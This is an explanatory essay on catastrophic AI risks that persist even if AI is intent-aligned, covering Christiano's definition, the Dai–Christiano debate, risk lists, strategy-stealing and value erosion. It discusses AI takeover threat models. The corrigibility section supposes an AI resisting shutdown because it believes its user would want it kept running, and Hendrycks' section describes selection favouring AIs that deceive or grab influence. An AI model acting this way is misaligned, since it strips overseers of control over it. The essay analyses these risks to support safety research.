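# Catastrophic risks from AI that does what its users want

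## What can go wrong if AI does what its users want?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems, acting on their own or used by people, will kill very large numbers of people or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Critch and Russell (2023) note in *TASRA* that most research papers on this risk concern a single advanced system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operator did not want. But AI could also contribute to a catastrophe even if every system tries to do what its user asks. A ruler with obedient AI soldiers and officials would no longer need the consent of human ones. Firms could automate so much of the economy that governments stop depending on their citizens. Two states could go to war because each fears that the other will get the technology first. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between these failures and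 misalignment, and about how much risk would remain if misalignment were solved.

### What "aligned" means

"Alignment" has several meanings, some so broad that an aligned AI by definition could not cause a disaster. The narrow meaning comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), he called this "intent alignment" and gave a stereotyped example of an AI that lacks it, one that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing.

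Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it is trying to do what H wants. He compares it to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for H but can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that H would mind it. If the assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. He also allows that an aligned AI could make the much more serious mistake of building an unaligned AI when it was trying to build an aligned one.

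So intent alignment does not imply that a system is competent, that its operator has good aims, or that the results will be good for everyone else. The definition puts no condition on who H is or what H wants. Some writers on AI governance call a system "directly aligned" when it pursues its operator's goals regardless of the harm to other people, and reserve "social alignment" for systems that take those people into account. Even decent operators with competent systems can jointly produce a result that none of them wanted, just as drivers who each pick the fastest road can cause a traffic jam.

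Christiano admits that his definition is "extremely imprecise". Nobody knows quite how to apply "motive" to a machine-learning system, and he finds "what H wants" harder still. A system might infer its user's wishes by a fixed procedure that usually works but can never discover that the user objects to creating simulated minds that suffer. The definition doesn't make clear whether this system is mistaken about what its user wants or was never really trying to find out.

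If "wants" means what the user would want after long reflection, many of the failures in later sections become alignment failures, since few people would endorse them on reflection. Christiano grants that a broader definition of alignment like this would be defensible, but he prefers a narrow one because he thinks the problems it leaves out are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. The need for different techniques is a good reason to keep the problems separate, but their urgency is a judgement about priorities, which a definition can't settle.

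### Takeover, extinction and bad futures

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values govern the world. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls extinction the most obvious case and says that a permanent dystopia would also count.

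People often conflate human extinction with AI takeover, but either can happen without the other. AIs that took over might leave humans alive, perhaps in some comfort, but with no say over what happens next. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone while every AI system kept obeying its owner. A worldwide dictatorship run by humans with obedient AI would involve neither extinction nor AI takeover, but it could still be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever.

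"Catastrophic" is a looser term than "existential". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths, or something comparably bad. A war that killed that many people would be catastrophic but not existential if civilisation recovered.

People also disagree about which catastrophes count as caused by AI. Suppose AI speeds up all of science, and two years later a weapon that would otherwise have taken fifty years to invent kills most of humanity. Some people would not say AI caused those deaths. A forecaster who excludes them will report a much lower risk "from AI" than one who includes them, even if both expect the same events.

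### The Dai–Christiano exchange

The question of what counts as alignment came up explicitly in 2019, in the discussion under Christiano's forum post *What failure looks like*. In the first part of the post, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which causes a slow catastrophe. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until they dominate the systems they arose in and cause sudden breakdowns. Christiano presented these as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment".

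Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, replied in the comments under the post that the risk has too many separate routes for one story to capture most of it. He added five scenarios:

- AI-powered "memetic warfare", meaning the use of AI to spread ideas as weapons, leaves all humans effectively insane.
- Groups of people set off to colonise the universe with the help of their AIs, and each builds its own utopia. Some of the utopias are terrible, and others waste what they could have been.
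- AI-run companies merge, because AIs can combine their goals or become copies of one another and so escape the coordination costs that humans face. Some countries let one AI run the whole economy in order to get ahead, and it eventually turns on humanity.
- The same incentive to merge leads AIs to fix their values early, since AIs without definite goals may find it harder to coordinate. They fix a version of human values that is terrible by the light of what people really value.
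- Computing hardware piles up before anyone finds the last missing piece of software, so that powerful AI arrives abruptly (a "hardware overhang").

Christiano saw easy merging and the hardware overhang as risk factors that worsen the failures in his own story without changing its outline. He classed memetic warfare, bad utopias and premature lock-in as different problems, "not related to intent alignment per se", but added that intent-aligned AI might help people deal with them.

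Dai thought this was close to backwards. Easy merging seemed to him a separate problem from intent alignment, while memetic warfare seemed an extreme case of getting what we can measure, which is the first half of Christiano's own story. He also asked what anyone should do differently depending on the category, and the exchange ended there.

Both of them have a point, because each scenario has more than one version. If a government tells its AI to break the morale of a rival population and the AI obeys, the AI is aligned, but the result is still memetic warfare. It is much closer to an alignment failure if a company trains a system to hold people's attention and the system wrecks the judgement of the users it was supposed to serve. In Dai's version of the merging scenario, the merged AI betrays its owners, which requires misalignment. But AI-run firms could also combine cheaply and squeeze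 out everybody else without any betrayal.

A more useful test is whether each version could still happen if every AI involved were trying to do what its operator wanted. This also partly answers Dai's last question. Alignment research could in principle remove the failures that require misalignment, but the others need a different remedy, such as a law, a treaty or a better defence.

Dai also worried that readers could mistake one vivid story for the whole of the risk. He had partly misread the post that way himself, and had missed the sentence limiting it to failures of intent alignment, in part because of a formatting bug. Later in the same thread, Christiano said that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If he is right, the problems his post left out make up a larger share of the remaining danger.

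### Thirty-five sources of risk

Dai also drew up a running list of the main sources of AI risk. It started with 26 entries, and the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo later became a co-author to keep it up to date. By August 2021 it had 35. Dai wanted the list to be complete enough that, if none of the entries came about, people could consider AI mostly eliminated as an existential risk, as far as anyone could tell.

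Some entries clearly require misalignment. Developers might specify the wrong goal, or training might give the system a goal nobody chose. A trained system might develop an "inner optimizer", a part that pursues its own objective. Somebody might put a minus sign in front of the function the system maximises. A system that seemed aligned in training might become misaligned in unfamiliar conditions.

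Others need nothing of the kind:

- People corrupt human values, on purpose or by accident.
- People freeze their current idea of the good before they have thought it through.
- People in control of AI cause an ethical disaster, such as suffering on a vast scale, before they reach moral maturity.
- The economics of advanced AI concentrates power among the humans who oversee it.
- Narrow AI tools make weapons of mass destruction cheap enough for many people to build.
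- Persuasion tools damage collective reasoning so badly that humanity stumbles into some other disaster.

A third group doesn't fit neatly into either of these two. Too little time for safety work, poor global coordination and very cheap computing power could contribute to almost any of the failures. Extortion between AIs is possible whether or not the AIs serve their owners. If humans with aligned AI slowly lose influence because they cannot compete, their own AI has not failed, but someone else's may have.

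People debated this list in 2025 in the forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which describes a range of "grand challenges" that very fast AI progress would bring, with takeover only one of them. The commenter Greg Colbourn objected that takeover is the default outcome and so outweighs all the other challenges. He cited a comment by Dai that drew on the list. Moorhouse replied that a high existential risk "as a result of AI" is a different claim from a high risk of AI takeover. Colbourn called this splitting hairs, because he said most of the list is about takeover, or at least about things AI might do rather than things done by the humans who control it.

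The first half of that doesn't hold up well. On a rough count, about a dozen of the 35 entries require a misaligned system, slightly more could happen without one, and the rest are shared causes or could fit either group. Colbourn's fallback is harder to refute, since AIs would be the ones carrying out extortion between AIs. But an AI that issues a threat because its owner ordered it to has not taken over anything. The number of entries is also weak evidence of probability, because Dai numbered a source separately when he wanted to make it salient, and he warned that some entries are causes or special cases of others.

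Moorhouse had a better argument, which doesn't depend on the list. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another puts it at 1%, and that work on takeover and work on everything else are equally tractable and equally neglected. The first person should think takeover work 60 times as important as the second does. But work on the other problems matters only if there is no takeover, which the first person thinks is 40% likely and the second 99%. So the first person should rate that work 40/99, or about 0.4 times, as important as the second does. A large disagreement about takeover therefore produces a fairly modest one about everything else. Colbourn, who puts the chance of takeover at about 90%, replied that his ratio would be about 0.1. His conclusion depends on a further claim about remedies, that the only way to avoid takeover is to stop building superintelligence and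 that this would make the other work redundant.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Other writers have classified AI risks without starting from alignment. Policy discussions in the late 2010s usually divided them into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, and proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risks come from the incentives and interactions surrounding a technology rather than from a single malicious user or faulty system.

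Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railway network of 1914 as an example. On one prominent reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still debate that reading, but if it is right, the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest, in effect, testing whether a change in the behaviour of one person, such as an engineer, would change the level of risk. If the risk would hardly change, the problem is probably structural.

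Structure also affects how AI behaves, and can contribute to what looks like a purely technical accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

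The case also shows a problem with the "structural" category, since incentives contribute to almost any disaster. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that the category's boundaries will be vague if "structural" means that structural causes were especially important. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people still blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes when they call them accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The word could therefore help a negligent developer avoid blame. It seems safer to treat most disasters as a mix of malice, incompetence and bad incentives, and to use "structural" when the incentives would have led to disaster even if the people involved had been careful and well-meaning.

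Critch and Russell tried to make their categories exhaustive. Their decision tree sorts risks into six types by whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. The first type is diffusion of responsibility, where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm. Their example is the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off US share values within minutes. Humans then stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell acknowledge that exhaustiveness proves little, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case but wouldn't be useful.

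Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks into four groups by cause: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the systems themselves). Only the last is mainly a matter of misalignment, though the other three can contribute to it, for instance when competition leads a company to release a system it has not made safe.

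Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come closest to isolating what alignment would and would not fix. They are arguing against the idea that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Supporters of a race often say that technical alignment research can make it safe. In reply the two philosophers list five catastrophic risks:

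1. Misaligned AGI takes over.
2. Someone who controls aligned AGI uses it to dominate the world for malevolent ends.
3. A state starts a preventive war to keep a rival from getting AGI.
4. Rapid AI progress causes a series of disruptions that weaken society until it collapses for good.
5. People hand over power to AI step by step under competitive pressure, although each system does as its users intend (other writers call this gradual disempowerment).

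They argue that alignment "by itself only eliminates the first risk". They call a system aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. This definition is more demanding than Christiano's because it includes some of the competence that Christiano leaves out, but four of the five risks remain even under this definition.

They say that aligned AGI may help to address the other four risks, but that these risks do not depend on misalignment and many of the remedies are social. Better machine learning will not by itself produce an agreement between the United States and China that removes the loser's reason to attack.

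Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that the five risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. But they acknowledge in a footnote that some of the risks may be negatively correlated. Misuse could be more likely if misaligned takeover is unrealistic, presumably because a would-be dictator gets little from an AI that won't follow orders. If that is right, progress on alignment would lower the risk of takeover but raise the risk of misuse, so the total risk would fall by less than the risk of takeover does.

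### Failures that alignment leaves open

The categories overlap, and the same few failures appear in most of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges, for instance, include highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power and value lock-in, as well as takeover. The table lists nine failures that could happen even if every user's AI were aligned with that user.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Why aligned AI does not by itself prevent it |
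|---|---|---|
| Loss of influence | People with aligned AI end up with a shrinking share of control over the future | Their AI respects their scruples and their need to stay alive, and a rival's AI may do neither |
| Value erosion | Competition punishes anyone who spends resources on what they care about | An aligned system can help its user compete, but it cannot call off the competition |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces human participation, and institutions stop needing people | Some employer, voter or official wanted each replacement |
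| Seizure of power | A small group uses AI to take control and keep it | The group's AI is aligned with the group |
| Value drift and corruption | Persuasion, flattery or bad arguments change what people want | The persuader's AI is doing its job, and the victim's AI may serve the new wants |
| Value lock-in | People fix one set of values beyond later correction | The users may sincerely want those values fixed |
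| Harmful cooperation between AIs | AI systems strike bargains at the expense of people outside them | Each system can be loyal to its own user while outsiders pay |
| War and extortion | States attack early out of fear, or actors use AI to make terrible threats | An aligned system carries out the attack or the threat that its owner orders |
| Attack outruns defence | Destructive weapons become cheaper than protection against them | One willing attacker with an obedient AI may be enough |

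## Would people with aligned AI keep their share of influence?

Even if people know how to build aligned AI, someone could still build an unaligned system, carelessly or on purpose. Suppose such a system ends up with 1% of the world's resources while people with aligned AI hold the other 99%. If those shares stayed the same, the loss would be small. But if the unaligned AI kept gaining influence faster than everyone else, people could eventually control almost nothing. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives an argument for expecting people to keep their 99%, then lists eleven ways the argument could fail.

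### The symmetry argument

If an AI holds 1% of the world's resources and people hold the rest, the people can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 players are in the same position and should expect the same final share. Together, the people should end up with 99% of the influence.

The argument comes from AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed prize of 1, with no negative shares. The shares depend on everyone's actions and perhaps on some unknown fact about the world, X. The game is symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares. Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number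 k above 1, can get an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k whatever X is, if it knows the other players' policies.

For an AI with 1%, k is 100. The large coalition splits into 99 teams, each the size of its rival, and each team independently copies the rival's policy (including the probabilities, if the rival acts at random). By symmetry, each team has the same expected share, s, as the rival. These 100 shares cannot add up to more than 1, so s is at most 1/100 and the coalition gets at least 99/100.

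An expected share is an average over possible outcomes, though. In a winner-takes-all contest that met all of Taylor's conditions, the AI would still take everything one time in a hundred. Smaller majorities also get a weaker guarantee. According to a commenter on Taylor's post, in some symmetric games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can't get more than half of the prize.

A majority can sometimes do much better than its size would suggest. In one of Taylor's games, players share the prize only if they choose the same action as most of the others, so a majority can agree on a random action that everyone else has to guess. Christiano similarly argues that in the real world, a large coalition of humans could stop a minority from doing something bad and wouldn't need to copy the minority's strategy.

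Even if the argument is correct, people would only keep the share of influence they start with, so someone who has almost nothing when the competition begins should expect to have almost nothing at the end.

### What the argument assumes

Taylor's players all have the same actions available, which may not be true of humans and AIs. Christiano therefore needs the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size has a similar strategy that would gain them roughly as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it.

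The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that one player could have used the other's plan. Christiano imagines that the aligned AI finds its strategy by the same procedure the unaligned AI used, so nobody has to spy on the unaligned AI or copy its moves one by one, as "stealing" might suggest.

To keep their share of influence, people need equal access to good strategies and an equal ability to carry them out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the first condition with a hedge fund that wants to copy a competitor but can't find out what the competitor is doing. Even if the fund learns that its competitor trains a machine-learning model on old market data, it may have no engineers who could do the same. Detailed knowledge can partly make up for this lack of skill, since the fund could manage without the engineers if it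 had the competitor's code and data.

Finally, the argument requires that people can save the influence they gain and later use it for any purpose, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. This premise also explains why some strategies don't undermine the argument. An AI that turned its 1% into paperclips would waste that 1% without gaining influence relative to everyone else.

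All three premises hold well for money, because an aligned AI can follow the same investment plan as an unaligned one and put the profits in a different bank account. They may not hold at all for political manoeuvres. Christiano gives the example of a parliament whose obscure rules allow moves that favour one set of values and that supporters of other values can't copy.

Taylor's model also assumes a prize of fixed size, but a real conflict could destroy much of what the parties are fighting over. Christiano thinks human decisions hardly affect how much of the universe is eventually within reach, because they might change the date of space colonisation by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. If so, the long-run outcome depends mainly on how much weight each party's preferences get. He makes an exception for extinction, which several of the failures on his list involve.

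### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano's list, in his order, is:

1. AI alignment fails. If every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, "build a smart AI" would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. He considers this the most important failure.
2. Values drift over generations. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to act on them. Christiano worries much less about this than about other kinds of drift, because he is open to the idea that later generations know better.
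3. Institutions have alignment problems too. If organisations with some kinds of goals, such as easily measured ones, are easier to build and run, those goals gain an advantage.
4. Humans are fragile. They want to stay alive, and may need to so that they can work out what they want and tell their AI, so a rival can gain leverage by threatening a plague.
5. Humans are open to persuasion. If an AI does "whatever Paul wants", an attacker can leave Paul alive and change what he wants.
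6. Some values are easier to spread by persuasion than others. A simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win more converts than subtler views.
7. Bargaining may favour a minority. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% can't copy the threat.
8. Reckless actors can use productive but dangerous technologies that cautious ones avoid. He thinks this matters less than deliberate attempts to kill everyone, which seem to him an easier route to extinction than accidents.
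9. AIs with explicit goals may find it easier to combine forces than people who are still making up their minds. He expects people to manage reasonably well with lotteries, votes and equal division of what they jointly produce.
10. Much of humanity's influence might run through simulations of civilisations like ours. He finds this hard to think about, but sees no particular reason why it would break the symmetry.
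11. People care about things other than long-run influence. They spend resources on the present, and may refuse to gain resources by ruthless means.

Solving alignment removes only the first of these outright. Aligned AI might help with several others, for instance by advising people on how to run an institution or detect manipulation. But people would still die, could still be persuaded, and would still want to enjoy some of what they have.

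Most of the remaining failures don't need an unaligned AI. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that some humans want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build an AI with that goal. This AI would be aligned with its operator but have the same destructive options as a misaligned one. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. He also thought the post should probably have included another failure, in which some people may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, even when others know how to build an aligned one. The unaligned AI's share of influence would then grow without any competition.

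Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, connected the failures to the premises they break. Influence may be easier to gather for some goals than for others, people want things besides influence, and the real world is not zero-sum. The last point matters even without threats, because a small group has little reason to help pay for public goods. If the 99% pay for protection against pandemics, the 1% gets the same protection and can spend everything it has on growth.

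Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true", but that it is close enough to true for people to act on it and treat its failures as separate problems. Rohin Shah largely agreed about the case in the argument, where people have solved alignment, control 99% of resources and aren't fighting each other, and he expects them to keep at least 99%. He was less sure how the world would get there, because in the scenarios that worry him most, nobody solves alignment and unaligned AIs get most of the resources.

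Many readers of Christiano's post were more sceptical. The forum let them give their own probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation. The median of the 23 answers is 28%, and only four are above 50%. A self-selected group of forum users can't settle the question, but most of those who answered would not treat the assumption as the default, even though they take the argument seriously.

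### Does deferring to the user cost too much?

Alignment could itself put people at a disadvantage, because an aligned AI defers to users who make mistakes. Dai argued that an AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that plans for its goals without them, especially when unaligned AIs can exploit them. An AI that takes only steps its user can understand may also miss complicated strategies that its rivals use.

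Dai described this as a tension between competitiveness and corrigibility. A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that accepts correction and helps its user stay in control. He gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the opponent is gaining better positions, but can only respond by handing every decision to another AI that plays directly to win.

Christiano replied that deferring to users is closer to following the instruction "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than "start a car company". The AI should follow the preferences a user would hold on reflection. A user may not be able to tell which resources will be useful, or even whether they are still in control, but would want the AI to get these things right. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy that helps with many different long-term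 goals, and Christiano thinks the user's AI should do at least that well.

Dai suspected that Christiano was using the word "preferences" in two senses. Some of Christiano's earlier writing described an AI that learns narrow aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such an AI sounds safe but not very competitive with one that acquires influence on its user's behalf, which sounds harder to keep safe. Christiano answered that he meant the narrow version as a step in training, not as the system people would deploy.

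That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the AI's idea of its user much more important. Dai pointed out that an AI may resist when the user tries to turn it off if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano allowed that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even where the user would on reflection prefer something else. But each safeguard of this kind lets the user overrule the AI by mistake, which was Dai's original worry.

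Handing over control would be harder than the chess example suggests, since a chess player at least knows what winning is. People who don't yet know what they want from the future can ask an AI to gather flexible influence for them, but they then have to trust it to judge which kinds of influence will be useful and to give them the final say later. So Christiano's reply shows how people could stay competitive, but only with a more demanding kind of alignment than following instructions the user understands.

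### Strategies that people cannot copy

Even with a perfect adviser, people could not benefit from every strategy an AI could use. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that an AI might gain power if all humans were dead, but humanity would not. For example, a paperclip maximiser that can survive a pandemic could use one to remove its competitors.

The essay suggests copying the AI's way of thinking instead of its actions. If an attacker's AI can find a way to kill everyone, an equally ingenious AI could perhaps develop a vaccine or find a way to disable the attacker's data centres. Christiano notes that machines also depend on complex infrastructure, so they might be fragile too. But equal ingenuity protects people only if defence is about as easy as attack. A majority may also need to know that the attacker exists before it can respond, and a small group planning to kill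 everyone has a strong reason to hide.

People could in principle protect themselves through extreme isolation. Christiano thinks it would be workable to put some humans in cold storage and revive them later, though he thinks this almost certainly won't be necessary and that most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was. To guard against manipulation, people could stop talking to others except under tightly controlled conditions, but they might find this harder to accept than physical isolation.

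Suppose that the AI with 1% has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone and surviving, and that the original shares hold if it fails. People's expected share falls from 99% to 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%, and the AI's rises from 1% to about 21%. The AI's starting share hardly matters. If it began with 0.1% and had the same chance of success, people's expected share would still be only about 80%. The average also understates how bad the outcome could be, because people have a one-in-five chance of ending up with nothing.

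Other advantages are milder. Christiano imagines an AI that has 1% of all resources and spends everything on influencing the future, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then spends 1 unit for every 9.9 that people spend, and ends up with about 9% of the long-run influence. This is a one-time loss for people, and he suggests that a majority might win some of it back, for example by taxing savers.

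A lasting difference in growth rates is much worse. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of one investor who triples their money every year while another doubles it. If an AI that starts with a 1% share grows like the first investor and people grow like the second, its share after t years is 3ᵗ / (3ᵗ + 99 × 2ᵗ), which is 37% after ten years and 97% after twenty. With growth rates of 11% and 10% a year instead, the AI would need about 500 years to reach half. A small handicap may matter little if the competition ends within a few decades, for instance because the parties agree on a permanent division of resources. If the competition never ends, any handicap that slows people's growth every year will eventually shrink their share to almost nothing.

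## Can competition force people to give up what they value?

Spending on anything other than growth is a handicap of this kind. A country that pays for parks and pensions has less left for factories and weapons than a rival that pays for neither. If the rival can then conquer it or buy it out, the country must give up the parks and pensions or risk losing the power to keep them. Value erosion is the loss of what people care about through choices like this one, and it can happen even if nobody's values change and every AI obeys.

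### How it would happen

Suppose AI improves gradually, many countries and companies get AGI at about the same time, and intent alignment turns out to be fairly easy. But people are no better at reaching agreements than they are today. Countries still compete for markets and sometimes go to war, though no war destroys the world.

Each country then has to set aside some of its resources for competing. The amount it needs depends on how much the others set aside, so when one country raises its share, the rest have to follow or risk defeat. This leaves less and less for everything else. Humanity's descendants might settle the whole galaxy and still spend nearly all they have on armies and on goods that sell. Anyone who refused to compete would have lost most of their resources by then, so their values wouldn't shape the outcome either.

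MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the term "value erosion" to unpublished 2019 notes by Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the essay on structural risk. They also describe two ways competition could reward people with fewer scruples. A country that protects the environment, or gives legal protection to digital beings, may grow more slowly than one that does neither. It may then keep its standards and lose influence, or lower its standards to keep up.

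### Two investors

A simple model shows how fast this could happen. Two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its returns on what it values, so its wealth grows at 8%. With continuous growth, the spender's share of their combined wealth after t years is

1 / (1 + e^(0.02t)),

where 0.02 is the gap between the two growth rates. The share falls from 50% to about 12% after 100 years. The table gives the result for other levels of spending.

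| Part of returns spent | Growth rate | Share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| 20% | 8% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

But the spender is still getting richer. After 100 years at 8%, it is about 3,000 times as rich as when it started, and it spends 3,000 times as much each year on what it values. If all it wants is parks, it has done very well. A falling share is a problem only if the spender cares about its influence over the world as a whole, or if the richer investor can use its lead to take the parks away.

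Suppose the richer investor could take everything once the spender's share fell below a quarter, which would happen after about 55 years. To hold its share from then on, the spender would also have to grow at 10%, which means spending nothing on what it values. Both investors would then reinvest everything forever, even though one still wants parks as much as before. So erosion requires both a threat and a difference in growth rates.

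### The evolutionary argument

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, imagined an extreme case of this, in which a wave of colonists spreads between the stars. They launch "seeds" towards "oases" around other stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases, only the colonists who keep up the highest sustainable average speed will stay near the front. Those who travel too slowly or linger too long "become outnumbered by others," as Hanson puts it in *The Great Filter*.

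This let him predict how colonists at the frontier would behave, including how long they would stay at each star and how many seeds they would launch, without knowing what they wanted. Colonists might begin with different aims, but those still at the front after many generations would be those who had acted as if only speed mattered.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied similar reasoning to minds. He suggested that evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while removing everything people value about being alive. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds find it efficient to hand more and more of their mental work to specialised modules, until no conscious person is left. In another, play, humour and art disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally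 coordinated policy to control evolution.

The best-known version of this idea is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, which uses the god Moloch to represent competition that nobody controls. When people compete for one thing, somebody finds a way to do better by sacrificing something else of value. The others have to make the same sacrifice or be replaced. Once they all have, nobody is ahead any more, but what they sacrificed is gone. *Notes From Moloch*, a reader's summary of the essay, lists arms races, education and government corruption among the examples.

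In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the argument to AI systems themselves. Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions, because developers make many systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. If deceiving people or gaining influence helps a system spread, those traits will become more common.

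Perfect alignment would prevent part of this. AI systems can be copied exactly, and error-correcting codes can prevent mutations far better than biology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save one loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Without new variation, selection cannot act within that workforce. But owners still differ. If some tell their AIs to grow at any cost and others tell theirs to stop for holidays, selection can favour the first kind of owner even if no AI changes.

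### Spending later

The spender in the model could avoid its decline by waiting to spend. If it reinvests everything for 100 years, it keeps its half and ends up about 22,000 times as rich as it began. If it instead spends a fifth of its returns along the way, its total spending and remaining wealth add up to about 3,700 times its starting wealth. If it doesn't mind when it spends, it therefore does about six times better by waiting.

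Some writers on space settlement give the same answer to Hanson. In their hypothetical example, a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives competes with another, often called "locusts", that only wants to spread. The first can send out the same probes as the locusts, with an added instruction to start creating happy lives once the race is over. A probe already has to carry an AI and a vast library, so one guess is that the instruction would slow it by about a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Even if that guess is a million times too low, the lag would be only 10,000 light-years, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

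This works because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends once everything reachable has been claimed. If the reachable universe had no limit, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the outcome.

Selection may also have far fewer generations to work with than Hanson assumed. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they make short hops, whereas probes sent over long distances would need only a few. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. If a civilisation can reach most galaxies directly from home, hardly any of its colonies need to be founded by earlier colonies, which leaves selection little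 to act on.

Patience is a strong reply, but it doesn't prevent all losses. If burning up whole star systems makes the locusts slightly faster, the patient civilisation has to burn them too for as long as speed still wins territory. It keeps its share, but the total shrinks. It can stop burning them near the end, when there is little left to claim.

Many things people value can't be postponed. Parents can't put off raising a child for a century, and a living tradition may not survive a long break. Patience works best for people who want as much of something as possible and don't care when they get it. A long contest would therefore favour them over people who care about those alive now, which would itself be a form of value erosion.

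Patient actors also need to be safe once they start spending. If attack is easier than defence, they must keep arming even after every galaxy has an owner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect star systems to be easier to defend than to attack, partly because a cloud of dust could destroy an attacker arriving near the speed of light, but they know of no standard analysis of the question.

### Property and treaties

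Hanson's result depends on nobody being able to enforce property rights in unclaimed oases. With secure property, the investor whose share falls to 12% can keep its parks and go on getting richer. It is more secure if it also owns the land under them, since someone with seven times as much money could outbid a tenant. But a law protects the slower investor only if the faster one can't ignore it, which gets harder to guarantee as the wealth gap grows.

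Treaties could also end the contest. In an arms race, both countries would often prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, so each gains from a deal that the other will keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help countries reach and keep such deals. Two countries might verifiably program their automated militaries to obey a treaty, and AI negotiators could use secret information to reach a deal and then forget that information.

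Locusts are harder to bargain with. They might accept a border to avoid a war they expect to lose, but they gain nothing from an agreement to slow down, because growth is all they want. Other people would have to contain them or stop anyone from creating them. Hanson (2003) wrote that nobody could take over from evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". Hanson (2008) was less stark, saying the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Any authority strong enough to stop locusts everywhere could also oppress everyone else.

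### Competition has also helped people

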